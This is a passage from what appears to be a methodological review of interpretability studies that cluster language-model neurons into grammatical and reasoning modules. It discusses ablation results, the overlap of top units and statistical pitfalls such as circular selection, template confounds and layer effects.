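| Chinese: anaphor number | 31.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Chinese: classifier-noun | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Chinese: anaphor gender | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

In Russian, agreement is less distinct than in English because its units also overlap substantially with those for unrelated phenomena. The main English result does not hold in Chinese, where different types of agreement share between 0.5% and 2.5% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance. Only sets within the same category overlap substantially. Kryvosheieva and colleagues nonetheless describe different types of agreement as drawing on overlapping units in all three languages.

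This may be because the Chinese phenomena are very different from the English ones. A Chinese noun needs a classifier that suits its meaning, such as its shape or whether it is alive, and the Chinese words for "he" and "she" differ only in writing. Perhaps models share units between kinds of agreement when the same feature, such as number, has to match, and not just because linguists call them all "agreement".

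Another comparison looked at one phenomenon, subject-verb number agreement, across many languages. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.8% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Languages with similar syntax are often related and so also have similar words and endings, which may account for some or all of the correlation.

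### What disabling a neuron can show

Overlap shows that two phenomena activate the same neurons, but a model may not need those neurons for either. Ablation tests the need directly. Researchers overwrite the activations of chosen neurons while the model is working and measure how much accuracy falls. The meaning of the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular:

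- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This removes the information about number, but later layers may never normally receive a 0 from this neuron, so some of the damage could come from the strange value.
- Mean ablation sets it to an average, such as 1.5. This removes the same information with a more normal value.
- Counterfactual ablation sets it to 1 when the subject is plural, copying the value from the matching singular sentence. This supplies false information, so it tends to do the most harm.

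If accuracy falls when neurons are disabled, the model needed them under those conditions. Disabling random neurons for comparison shows whether the effect is specific to the chosen ones. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret because other neurons may carry the same information, as the redundant units in BERT did. Counterfactual ablation can also overlook neurons that a task needs. If a neuron's activation is 3 in both versions of a sentence, swapping the values changes nothing, even if setting the neuron to 0 would make the model fail at the task.

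Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected each phenomenon's units using half of its sentence pairs, then disabled them by zero ablation and measured accuracy on the other half. Disabling the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but between 3.9 and 5.5 in four other models and only 0.8 in DeepSeek, which is less than the average drop for random units. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9 points.

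The researchers also tried a form of mean ablation, which narrowed the gap to 7.9 points against 5.8. They replaced each ablated unit's value with the average over all units in all layers, instead of the unit's own average. In five models this average is almost zero, so the test nearly repeats zero ablation. The greater harm from random units presumably comes mostly from Gemma and GPT-2, where the replacement could be far from a unit's normal value. The test is therefore a poor check on whether zero ablation exaggerated the original effect.

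A more serious limitation is that the researchers disabled each phenomenon's units only while testing that same phenomenon. Disabling the units for subject-verb agreement might harm the model's performance on ellipsis just as much, or its performance on English in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses are mainly correlational and that further interventions are needed to establish how heavily agreement depends on the shared units.

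### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues made the missing comparison, but between broader abilities. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. A physical task might ask whether an object floats or sinks, and a social one how someone feels after winning a competition. These four domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, although neuroscientists haven't tested many of the individual tasks. They ran the tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task.

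The overlaps at this threshold, 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them, are Jaccard indices, so they aren't directly comparable with the BLiMP figures. For two lists of 1,311 neurons, the size used in the smallest model, an index of 12.9% means about 300 shared neurons, or 23% of each list. An index of 3.0% means about 76, or 6%. Random lists would share one or two. Lists from different domains are therefore mostly distinct, but they share far more neurons than expected by chance.

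To test whether the models need these neurons, the researchers selected neurons with one task and used counterfactual ablation on another. For example, they could take the neurons for determiner-noun agreement, give the model a sentence with a plural subject, and set those neurons to their values for the singular version. If the model then chose a singular verb, both kinds of agreement must depend on some of the same neurons. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different ones:

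| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains | Loss when other domains' neurons are disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

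Formal reasoning has a lot of weight in the averages because its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs of source and target tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them, still a large difference. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in losses was not statistically significant in either direction.

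The main result held in all six models, with overlap 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. Depth alone can't explain this separation, because the neurons for all four domains were most common in the same middle-to-late layers, although language also had many in early layers.

The researchers repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the neurons' activations with zeros or means. Losses within domains were much smaller, at 1.5 to 8.5 points instead of 5.6 to 32.9, but losses across domains never exceeded 1.3 points. This check matters because the counterfactual method could have missed neurons that a task needs but whose activations are the same in both versions of the task.

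### How strong is the case for four domains?

The ARI of 0.78 between Han and colleagues' task clusters and the four domains comes from cutting the tree into exactly four groups. A different number might fit better, since formal reasoning, for instance, might divide naturally into arithmetic, logic and code. Comparing cluster quality across different numbers of groups would test this.

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because their prompts have similar meanings. To test this, the researchers ran the same clustering procedure on measures of similarity between the prompts. SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a vector, gave the highest ARI, 0.39. Averaged word vectors gave 0.36, weighted word counts 0.12, and Qwen's own input vectors 0.04.

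They also used regressions to check whether belonging to the same domain predicted shared neurons after controlling for each kind of similarity. It did in every case, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Similarity in meaning may therefore explain a good part of the overlap, though not all of it.

Their other main control was GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that does well on the language tasks but fails most of the reasoning tasks. If the prompts or the method alone produced the groups, GPT-2 should have them too. In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high when the language tasks were excluded. Han and colleagues conclude that the groups depend on the model's ability to do the tasks. They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in the large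 models, but their reported effect sizes (Cohen's d) are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others, which is closer to a factor of two.

GPT-2 is also too limited to be a strong control. It has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is only 37 neurons per task, and a single shared neuron gives an index of 1.4%. On the reasoning tasks, it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a question. In those cases, attribution patching has no correct behaviour to trace, so it would probably fail to find coherent groups even if similar prompts create them in more capable models.

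Neither control rules out an effect of prompt format. Seven of the nine physical tasks, and so 21 of the 36 pairs in the domain, use the same template, in which two solved examples come before the question. The researchers added the examples because accuracy was too low without them. The template's wording is identical in both versions of a question, so it doesn't directly contribute to the difference that attribution patching measures. But it requires the model, at the last token, to match a new scenario to a label from the examples, such as "absorbs" or "reflects". Neurons that do this matching could appear in all seven tasks without having anything to do with physics.

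Three of the social tasks also include two solved examples, which might help explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. The researchers could test this by asking the physical questions in several formats and asking questions from every domain in the shared format.

In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions of a question differ only in whether they ask "Which is right?" or "Which is wrong?", so a neuron that responds to this word could get a high score even if it contributes nothing to the deduction. The two physical tasks outside the shared template have a similar weakness, with changes such as "easier to stack" to "harder to stack".

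### One language domain, mostly agreement

Even if the four domains are real, they provide little evidence about modules within language, because all eight language tasks belong to one domain. Five of these tasks test agreement, and a sixth asks for the singular or plural of an invented noun. The other two test the use of "any" and the ability to name the category that a list of things belongs to. Agreement was also the most coherent part of grammar in the BLiMP comparison, so a language domain made up mostly of agreement tasks would look coherent even if grammar as a whole were not.

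The average loss of 20.4 points doesn't show whether there is a module for agreement or one for language in general. The five agreement tasks form 20 of the 56 combinations of source and target within the domain. If each of these 20 caused a loss of 50 points and each of the other 36 caused a loss of 4, the average would be 20.4, and the losses would suggest an agreement module. The average would also be 20.4 if all 56 combinations caused the same loss, which would suggest a general language module.

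Other research suggests that the boundary around language, and the divisions within it, are less clear. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compared the circuits for formal tasks, such as syntax and word forms, with those for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. According to Han and colleagues, it found only partial separation. They object that the functional category combines several abilities that the brain keeps apart. The objection is reasonable, but separating those abilities wouldn't show whether the formal tasks form one group or several.

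The conclusion that models have no generic syntax units comes from BLiMP minimal pairs, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues identified general language units by comparing sentences with non-words. A unit that helps to process every sentence could be equally active on "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". It would then score zero on the minimal pair, but the comparison with non-words would identify it. The BLiMP results are therefore evidence against units that detect every kind of grammatical error, but they do not rule out units that process grammar in general, so they may be compatible with the damage that AlKhamissi and colleagues caused by disabling general language units. Han and colleagues report that the results were mixed when AlKhamissi and colleagues extended their approach to reasoning.

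In the BLiMP comparison, filler-gap dependencies shared only 13.2% of their units with each other. But *Causal interventions reveal shared structure across English filler-gap constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies mechanisms that several of these constructions share. Kryvosheieva and colleagues mention this paper as a contrast to their own conclusion.

Both findings could be correct. A shared mechanism might be spread across many units, each with a modest score, while units that respond to something specific to one construction fill the top 1%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss representations that are distributed across units or lie along directions in activation space. Low overlap between lists of top units is therefore weak evidence that two phenomena have separate mechanisms.

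### Grouping concepts by the units that produce them

Ablation identifies units that are necessary for a behaviour. Ernst and colleagues instead looked for units sufficient to produce text expressing a given concept, and they clustered 150 concepts by the units those concepts shared.

Ernst and colleagues say that most of the 26 clusters are semantically coherent, but they support this with examples instead of a comparison with random groups. Some clusters are convincing, such as one containing vulnerability, stigma, loss and distress, and another containing reports, academic journals and data sets. But a cluster of 14 concepts includes past-tense verbs, real estate, cities, security and particle physics. Grammatical concepts don't form their own group. Future events are grouped with obligation and the word "provided", not with past-tense verbs.

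Different methods can select different units for the same concept. For example, the units that are best for making a model write in the past tense may not be the ones it uses to detect an incorrect past tense. A cluster based on steering could therefore differ from one based on minimal pairs even if both are accurate.

### From shared neurons to clusters of neurons

The results for language and reasoning fit the pattern of a double dissociation. Disabling language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points but on the other domains by only 0.5. Disabling the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on their own tasks by 8 to 32 points but on language by only 0.4, so language isn't simply the more fragile ability.

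Han and colleagues use the term "double dissociation" for a much smaller demonstration, in which Qwen2.5-32B answered a question about rubber bands. With its language neurons disabled, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right, and with its physical-reasoning neurons disabled, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This single answer illustrates the effect, but the evidence for it comes from the averages over many tasks.

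There is no comparable result within grammar. Getting one would require disabling the agreement units and testing ellipsis, for example, then disabling the ellipsis units and testing agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues already have the lists of units and the test sentences, so a natural next step would be to disable each of the 67 lists in turn and test all 67 phenomena.

A double dissociation also wouldn't prove that the neurons form separate groups. For example, the importance of 1,000 neurons for grammar could increase evenly from 0 to 1 while their importance for arithmetic decreases evenly from 1 to 0. Disabling the 100 neurons that matter most for grammar would remove 19% of grammar's total support and 1% of arithmetic's. Disabling the 100 that matter most for arithmetic would do the opposite. The two sets share no neurons and produce a clear double dissociation, even though the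 neurons form a continuum.

If we disable the top 500 neurons for grammar instead, grammar loses 75% and arithmetic 25%, so the ratio falls from 19 to 3. Han and colleagues found a similar decline in Qwen2.5-32B. Disabling the top 0.05% of neurons for a domain caused a loss 12.9 times as large in that domain as in others, but with the top 5% the ratio was only 2.6. They explain this as they explain the decline in overlap at looser thresholds. Their explanation reasonably describes the data, but it applies equally well to a continuum and to distinct modules surrounded by shared neurons.

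Pairwise overlap also doesn't show whether every pair of phenomena shares the same neurons. Suppose three phenomena each have 100 top neurons, and every pair shares 20. The same 20 neurons might be on all three lists, or each pair might share a different 20, with no neuron on all three lists. The pairwise overlaps are identical in both cases, so a dendrogram built from them can't distinguish the two.

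For agreement, the published averages set an upper limit on the size of such a core. A unit on every agreement list must be in the overlap between every pair of lists, and anaphor agreement shares an average of 15.3% of its units with the other kinds. A core common to all agreement in English can therefore make up no more than about 15% of a list, or roughly 200 of 1,310 units, and it could be empty. Counting how many of the 16 agreement lists each unit appears on would show the core's actual size.

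## How can clustering produce modules that are not there?

Clustering can produce a convincing dendrogram even when the model has no modules. False groups can come from the algorithm, the selection of neurons, the test sentences, the model's architecture or the researcher's choices. Most of these sources produce a recognisable pattern in the tree, and each can be detected with a control, but few published studies have run all the controls.

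### Trees from noise and gradients

The algorithm keeps merging the two nearest groups until one is left, whatever the data. Suppose 1,000 neurons have profiles of random numbers over 67 phenomena. The correlations between them average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so nearly all the correlation distances lie between 0.6 and 1.4. A few pairs merge just below 0.5 by chance, and with average linkage the last groups merge near 1, so nearly all the joins are in the upper half of the tree. Real modules would produce low joins inside each module, then a long stretch with no joins before the modules merged.

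A smooth gradient is more misleading than noise. Suppose 1,024 neurons have scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1 on a single phenomenon. If ties are broken so that groups stay equal in size, Ward's linkage merges neighbours into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on up to two groups of 512. By the Ward distance formula, the last join has a height of 64, and the two joins below it each have a height of 8. The tree has two tall branches and looks like strong evidence for two types of neuron, although the scores have no gap. Plotting software can strengthen this impression. By default, the Python library SciPy gives a separate colour to each branch that forms below 70% of the tree's full height, so it would plot this gradient in two colours.

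Finding a boundary between the groups doesn't show that they are real modules either. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) that a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points into any two groups, even if all the points come from the same distribution. With 67 scores per neuron, a flat boundary can likewise separate any 68 neurons into any two groups, even if the groups were assigned at random.

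A simple control for noise is to shuffle each phenomenon's scores among the neurons and cluster again. This keeps the values in every column but destroys the correlations between columns. If the real tree looks like the shuffled ones, it shows no structure beyond noise. But a gradient can also make the real tree differ from the shuffled ones, even if there are no modules. If neurons vary smoothly in how strongly they respond to agreement, their scores on all the agreement sets rise together, and shuffling removes that pattern too. Detecting a gradient requires artificial data that keep the correlations but have no gaps between groups of neurons, which more formal tests use.

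Of the studies that grouped neurons, the one by Zhang and colleagues came closest to using such a control. They compared their groups with random ones, which tested whether the real groups matched functions better, but not whether there were gaps between them. Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels of their 46 tasks and found that the clusters and domains were very unlikely to match so well by chance (p < 0.0001). They also made four control clusterings using only the similarity of the prompts, and three passed the same test, two of them with p < 0.001. A significant result therefore shows that a grouping is related to the four domains, but it is weak evidence that the model has separate modules.

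### Selecting the strongest neurons

Most studies discard weakly responding neurons before looking for groups, and this alone can create specialists. Suppose every neuron has scores on two phenomena, and the scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Plotted against each other, they form one round cloud with no groups. A researcher then keeps only the neurons that score above 2 or below −2 on at least one phenomenon:

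chance of passing on a given phenomenon = 0.0455

chance of passing on at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0455)² = 0.089

chance of passing on both = 0.0455² = 0.0021

share of survivors that pass on only one = 1 − 0.0021 / 0.089 = 0.977

About 8.9% of neurons survive the selection, and 97.7% of these pass on only one phenomenon. Neurons that pass only on the first phenomenon have an average absolute score of 2.37 on it and 0.72 on the second. For neurons that pass only on the second, these averages are reversed. Across all survivors, the correlation between the two absolute scores is about −0.75, although it was zero beforehand.

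Ward's linkage would group these remaining neurons into two distinct branches, one for each phenomenon. With signed scores there would be four branches, because each phenomenon has neurons that respond in either direction. The branches are separated by a gap because the neurons that lay between them were discarded.

Adding more phenomena doesn't solve the problem. If scores on 67 phenomena were independent and a researcher kept the top 1% of neurons for each, 49% of all neurons would be on at least one list, and 70% of those would be on only one. If the cutoff were the top 0.1%, 6.5% of neurons would be on at least one list, and 97% of those would be on only one. A stricter cutoff therefore makes the same unstructured data look more specialised.

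Noise makes this worse when a researcher uses the same sentences to select neurons and to describe them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this reuse of data circular analysis, or "double dipping". In one demonstration, they used brain scans of people judging pictures of objects. They selected voxels that differed between any two conditions, using all the data, and only then split the data into halves to train and test a classifier. The classifier identified the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy each. They then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

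Selection can also distort a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, then selected voxels by how much more they responded to A than to D. The selected voxels responded significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test would give about 5. Similarly, neurons selected for high agreement scores will tend to look more specialised in agreement than they are, even if they do respond to it.

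Circular analysis was common in neuroscience. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one instance, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a case in which a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so the researchers group the neurons by their activity before treatment and find that the least active ones became more active. Some of those neurons had low activity only by chance, so their activity was likely to rise even without treatment.

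Clustering splits neurons by their scores, so testing whether the clusters differ on those scores is circular. For example, if we draw scores for 100 neurons from a single bell curve and split them at the median, a t-test comparing the two halves gives a t of about 13. A significantly higher agreement score in the agreement cluster therefore isn't evidence of a separate module.

The remedy is to select neurons with one set of sentences, cluster them with a second, and test the clusters with a third. If the scores in the two-phenomenon example were pure noise, the selected neurons' new scores would form a round cloud again and the two branches would disappear. If half of the variation in the scores were real, neurons selected with a score of 2.4 would average 1.2 on the new sentences, and the branches would be less distinct.

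But separate data would not help if the scores were perfectly reliable. The same neurons would get the same scores on any sentences, so the two branches would reappear every time, even though the full population is one cloud. A researcher has to put the discarded neurons back to expose this, for example by clustering a random sample of all neurons and checking whether the gap is still there.

Published studies have taken some of these precautions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units with half of their sentence pairs and used the other half to measure the effect of disabling them. Han and colleagues tested the effect of disabling a task's neurons only on other tasks, because harm to the same task would be a trivial result. Dalvi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues clustered every unit, so no cutoff could have removed the units between clusters. The abstract of *Neuron-Level Linguistic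 Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, the study most exposed to the problem, mentions neither separate sentences nor a comparison with unselected neurons.

### What the test sentences have in common

Two columns of the table may rise and fall together because of the test sentences rather than the model. The simplest case is a pair of near-duplicate tests. Warstadt and colleagues deliberately included such pairs in BLiMP, for completeness, wherever they could illustrate the same rule in two ways. The two determiner-noun sets that share 86% of their top units have a Jaccard distance of 0.25, while two sets that share 5% have a distance of 0.97. In a tree of phenomena, the near-duplicates would therefore form a tight pair far below everything else, and the pair would look like a module mainly because the benchmark tests one rule twice.

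In a tree of neurons, near-duplicate sets each count towards the distance between neurons, which can create a false module. Suppose a model has ten independent abilities, one for agreement and one for each of BLiMP's nine other categories, and that neurons vary equally and smoothly in their sensitivity to each. Suppose also that each neuron scores the same on every set in a category. Agreement then fills 16 columns of the table, argument structure nine and ellipsis two.

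Splitting the neurons into two halves by their agreement scores removes about 15% of the total variation, compared with 2% for a split by ellipsis. Ward's linkage is designed to keep the variation within groups low, so the highest division in its tree would tend to separate neurons with high and low agreement scores. A benchmark with 16 ellipsis sets and two agreement sets would produce an "ellipsis module" from the same neurons. The control is to repeat the clustering many times with an equal number of sets from each category, such as two, and check whether the agreement branch still appears. None of the studies that clustered neurons reports doing this.

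Templates can have a similar effect. All the sentences in a BLiMP set have much the same structure, so any two pairs from one set share more than the rule they test. One of the main results of *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* is that, averaged over 104 models, activation differences were much more similar for pairs from the same set than for pairs from different sets. The gap roughly halved when the researchers compared broader categories, and it halved again for the broadest fields, such as syntax and semantics. They interpret this as evidence that models follow fine-grained linguistic categories but not broad ones. Shared templates would produce the same pattern, because each of the finest categories has its own template.

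The study checked whether sentences with similar meanings produced similar activation differences, and found only a weak correlation. This makes topic an unlikely explanation, but the template could still be one, because a measure of meaning doesn't capture it.

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024), which studies attention heads instead of neurons, shuffles the sentences within each BLiMP set before pairing them. An acceptable sentence then has a partner with different words, which should make it harder to rely on surface features. But both sentences come from the same set, so cues from the template remain. Shuffling also gives up the main advantage of minimal pairs, that vocabulary effects largely cancel. A stronger control is to write new sentences with different structures for the same rule, or to use another benchmark, as Kryvosheieva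 and colleagues did for two of the categories.

The final word of a sentence may also produce false modules. Warstadt and colleagues illustrate each of the 12 categories with one pair of sentences, and in five pairs the final words differ: anaphor agreement ("themselves", "herself"), binding ("him", "himself"), determiner-noun agreement ("chair", "chairs"), ellipsis ("few", "important") and island effects ("fixing", "bikes"). In the other seven pairs, the final word is the same.

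If a researcher strips the punctuation and reads the activation at the last token, a neuron that responds to particular words could score high on sets from the first five categories and low on the rest. The resulting cluster would cut across traditional grammatical categories, and researchers might propose a theory to explain it, even though its phenomena share only the position where the sentences differ. Shared words may also explain why *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* found that one binding set closely resembles the sets for anaphor agreement, since both categories test words such as "himself". Adding a neutral phrase to the end of every sentence would again be a useful control, and clustering the sets by their critical words alone would show how much of the tree can be explained by vocabulary.

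Sentence length needs a similar check. BLiMP matches length by counting vocabulary entries, and "visit" and "drop by" are one entry each, so some pairs differ in their number of words. Warstadt and colleagues say these differences are generally random, so they should not favour acceptable or unacceptable sentences. But a model splits text into tokens, and it may split one form of a word into more tokens than another. If the unacceptable sentences in several sets tended to be one token longer, neurons that respond to position would score high on all those sets and could form a "domain-general" cluster. Han and colleagues avoided this by removing every pair whose two prompts had different numbers of tokens.

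### Outlier units and layers in disguise

Some transformer units have much larger or more variable activations than others. These outlier dimensions are a particular problem in the residual stream, where the same coordinate can stand out across successive layers.

For example, suppose most units have a standard deviation of 1 across sentences, and an outlier has a standard deviation of 50. With 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable sentences, treated as independent samples, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.2 between the outlier's two averages. An ordinary unit with a real, fairly strong effect might have a difference of 0.5. If the scores are raw differences, the outlier will seem highly sensitive to nearly every phenomenon, even though it responds to none of them.

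In a dendrogram with Euclidean distance, a lone outlier appears as a single leaf that joins at the top, while all the other units join near the bottom. A cut into five groups may then return four single units and one group with everything else. If the outlier is the same coordinate in 30 consecutive layers, and its values carry over from one layer to the next, those 30 units form a tight branch, far from all the others, that looks exactly like a general-purpose module.

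Dividing by the standard deviation, as the t-statistic does, largely removes this problem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested for outliers with their reassigned labels and found almost no excess overlap. But that result is an average over many units, so it could miss a single outlier. Gemma's top 1% contains 870 units, so one outlier that appeared in every selection would raise the overlap by only about 0.1 percentage points. The Gemma unit on 52 of the 67 lists could be such an outlier, and counting how often it is selected with the reassigned labels would show whether it is.

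Deleting unusual units would be a mistake because it could remove neurons linked to grammar. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* found such neurons by looking for output distributions far from a bell curve. A safer approach is to cluster with and without the outliers and report the ARI between the two results for the units included in both.

Layers can produce false modules even when no unit is an outlier, because neurons in the same layer receive the same input vectors. The procedure in *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* seems especially vulnerable, since it chooses layers for their high average sensitivity. Suppose it takes some neurons from an early layer where sensitivity to syntax peaks, and others from a late layer where sensitivity to concepts peaks. Clustering them together could easily return a syntax branch and a concept branch that would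 only reflect the choice of layers. Colouring each leaf of the dendrogram by layer would show this immediately.

Depth also affects comparisons between phenomena. Two random lists of 1,310 units from the whole of Mistral-7B would share about 13 units. Two random lists from the same three of its 32 layers would share about 140, or 10.7% of each list, even if the phenomena were unrelated. Lists from opposite ends of the model would share none.

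Kryvosheieva and colleagues compare their overlaps with the 1% expected if units were drawn at random from the whole model, but they also report that units for different phenomena concentrate at different depths. Units for control and raising are mostly in the final layers, as are those for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement. Different kinds of agreement overlap by 15% to 23%, which is more than depth would produce in this example, but the overlaps of 13% or 14% within categories such as ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies are not much more than depth would produce. A fairer baseline would draw random units with the same distribution across layers as each phenomenon's actual units.

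Han and colleagues' four domains peak in the same layers, so depth can't explain all of the separation between them. But language is the only domain with many neurons in early layers, and it also has the sharpest boundary with the others, so part of that boundary could come from depth. The same baseline would show how much. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by forming their groups separately in each layer.

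A cluster that matches a layer describes something real about the model, but researchers already know that layers differ. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that presenting existing knowledge as a discovery is a form of circular reasoning, and estimates that it has affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade. He suggests building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether the proposed discovery adds anything to it. For neurons, the benchmark could include each neuron's layer, its overall responsiveness and the near-duplicate tests. Modules would then need to explain similarities between neurons that the benchmark does not.

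### Choosing the clearest tree

The last source of false modules is trying many clustering procedures and publishing the clearest tree. Readers cannot tell from the dendrogram whether this happened or the procedure was fixed in advance.

The chance of a false result rises quickly with the number of attempts. Suppose that on data without modules, each procedure has a 5% chance of producing a tree that passes a test of clarity. Ten independent attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one such tree, and 60 would give 95%. Different procedures applied to the same data aren't independent, so the true figures would be lower, but still well above 5%.

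Researchers can find modules that are not there without being dishonest. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, which looks for this problem in research on electrical brain responses, describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for so many months that they forget which came first. It uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes with arbitrary choices in the analysis. If a grouping of neurons changes a lot with such choices, it may reflect the settings more than the model.

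The evidence on vibration is uneven. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* provides the most thorough evidence, comparing several distances and linkage methods. Yu and colleagues compared six clustering methods, but mostly to show that their own performed best. Han and colleagues varied the threshold and the type of ablation, but reported the clustering with only one linkage method, one number of neighbours and one cut.

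Researchers can still explore safely if they run the same search on the artificial data. They would shuffle the table or generate a smooth one, try all 60 procedures on it, keep the clearest tree, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The best tree from the real neurons would then have to be clearer than nearly all of these trees, which come from data with no modules. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the same principle in their simulated brain scans, where they ran 1,000 simulations without any effect and recorded the largest cluster in each.

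## Which tests separate real modules from artefacts?

Tests for clusters measure different things, so a researcher needs several. A dendrogram can match the original distances closely without containing any groups. Groups can recur in new data without being separate from each other, and a split can be statistically significant even when the neurons form a smooth gradient. Most of these tests are informative only when their results are compared with those from a null model, meaning artificial data that contain no modules.

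### Does the tree fit the distances?

The cophenetic correlation measures how faithfully a dendrogram represents the distances it was built from. It is the correlation, across all pairs of neurons, between the original distance and the height at which the tree first joins the pair. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

Average linkage on the line of five scores used earlier (0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6) gives a cophenetic correlation of 0.61, which suggests that a tree describes a line poorly. Adding a sixth neuron with a score of 50 raises the correlation to 0.998, although the first five neurons are no more grouped than before. The tree closely reproduces the five large distances to the new neuron, and these dominate the correlation. The cophenetic correlation is therefore useful for comparing linkage methods on the same distances, but a high value isn't evidence of modules.

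### Are the groups separated?

The silhouette compares each neuron's own group with the nearest alternative:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the neuron's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the neuron clearly belongs in its group, 0 means it lies on a boundary, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. Researchers usually report the average over all neurons and, as a common rule of thumb, treat an average above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure.

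A continuous spread of scores can pass that threshold. If neurons' scores on one phenomenon are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and we cut the range in half, the average silhouette is 0.63. Cutting a bell curve in half gives 0.55. The neurons near the cut show that there is no gap between the two halves, but they barely lower the average because most neurons are far from the cut.

The silhouette also can't indicate that there is only one group, because b requires a second. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, can do this. Let W(k) be the variation that remains within groups when we divide the neurons into k groups. W(k) tends to fall as k rises, so the gap statistic compares it with its value in reference data scattered uniformly over the same range:

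gap(k) = average log W(k) in the reference data − log W(k) in the real data

The researcher chooses the smallest number of groups, k, whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus that gap's standard error. With enough neurons, this rule correctly finds one group in both the evenly spread scores and the bell curve. Splitting the evenly spread scores in half removes 75% of their variation, the same as in the reference data, while splitting the bell curve in half removes only 64%.

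Correlated phenomena cause more trouble because they can make neurons appear to form groups. If neurons' scores on two agreement sets rise together, the neurons lie along a diagonal, while the reference data fill the whole square. Cutting the diagonal in half removes much more variation than cutting the square. Tibshirani and colleagues also proposed aligning the reference data with the main directions of variation, which helps. Even so, John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, found that on five sets of cancer data the gap statistic kept rising with the number of groups, regardless of the structure, and concluded that it isn't well suited to data on the activity of thousands of genes. Tables of neuron scores also have many correlated columns, so the gap statistic may be unreliable for them too.

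### Do the groups recur?

If a grouping reflects the model, it should reappear with new sentences. The simplest check is to split the sentences in half, score the neurons on each half, cluster each set of scores, and calculate the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two groupings. A low ARI shows that the groups depend heavily on the choice of sentences.

A high ARI is harder to interpret, because an arbitrary division can also be repeatable. Suppose neurons' scores on one phenomenon form a single bell curve, and we split the neurons at the median score in each half of the data. If the scores from the two halves of the data correlate at 0.9, the expected ARI is 0.51. If they correlate at 0.99, it is 0.83. The ARI is evidence of modules only if it is higher than the null model produces with equally reliable scores.

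Christian Hennig's bootstrap method, published in 2007, assesses each group separately. The researcher draws a new sample of neurons with replacement, clusters it, and records the Jaccard index between each original group and its best match in the new clustering. After about 100 repetitions, a group with an average index below 0.6 is untrustworthy, and one above 0.75 counts as stable. Separate scores are useful for dendrograms because one branch may be much more stable than the others.

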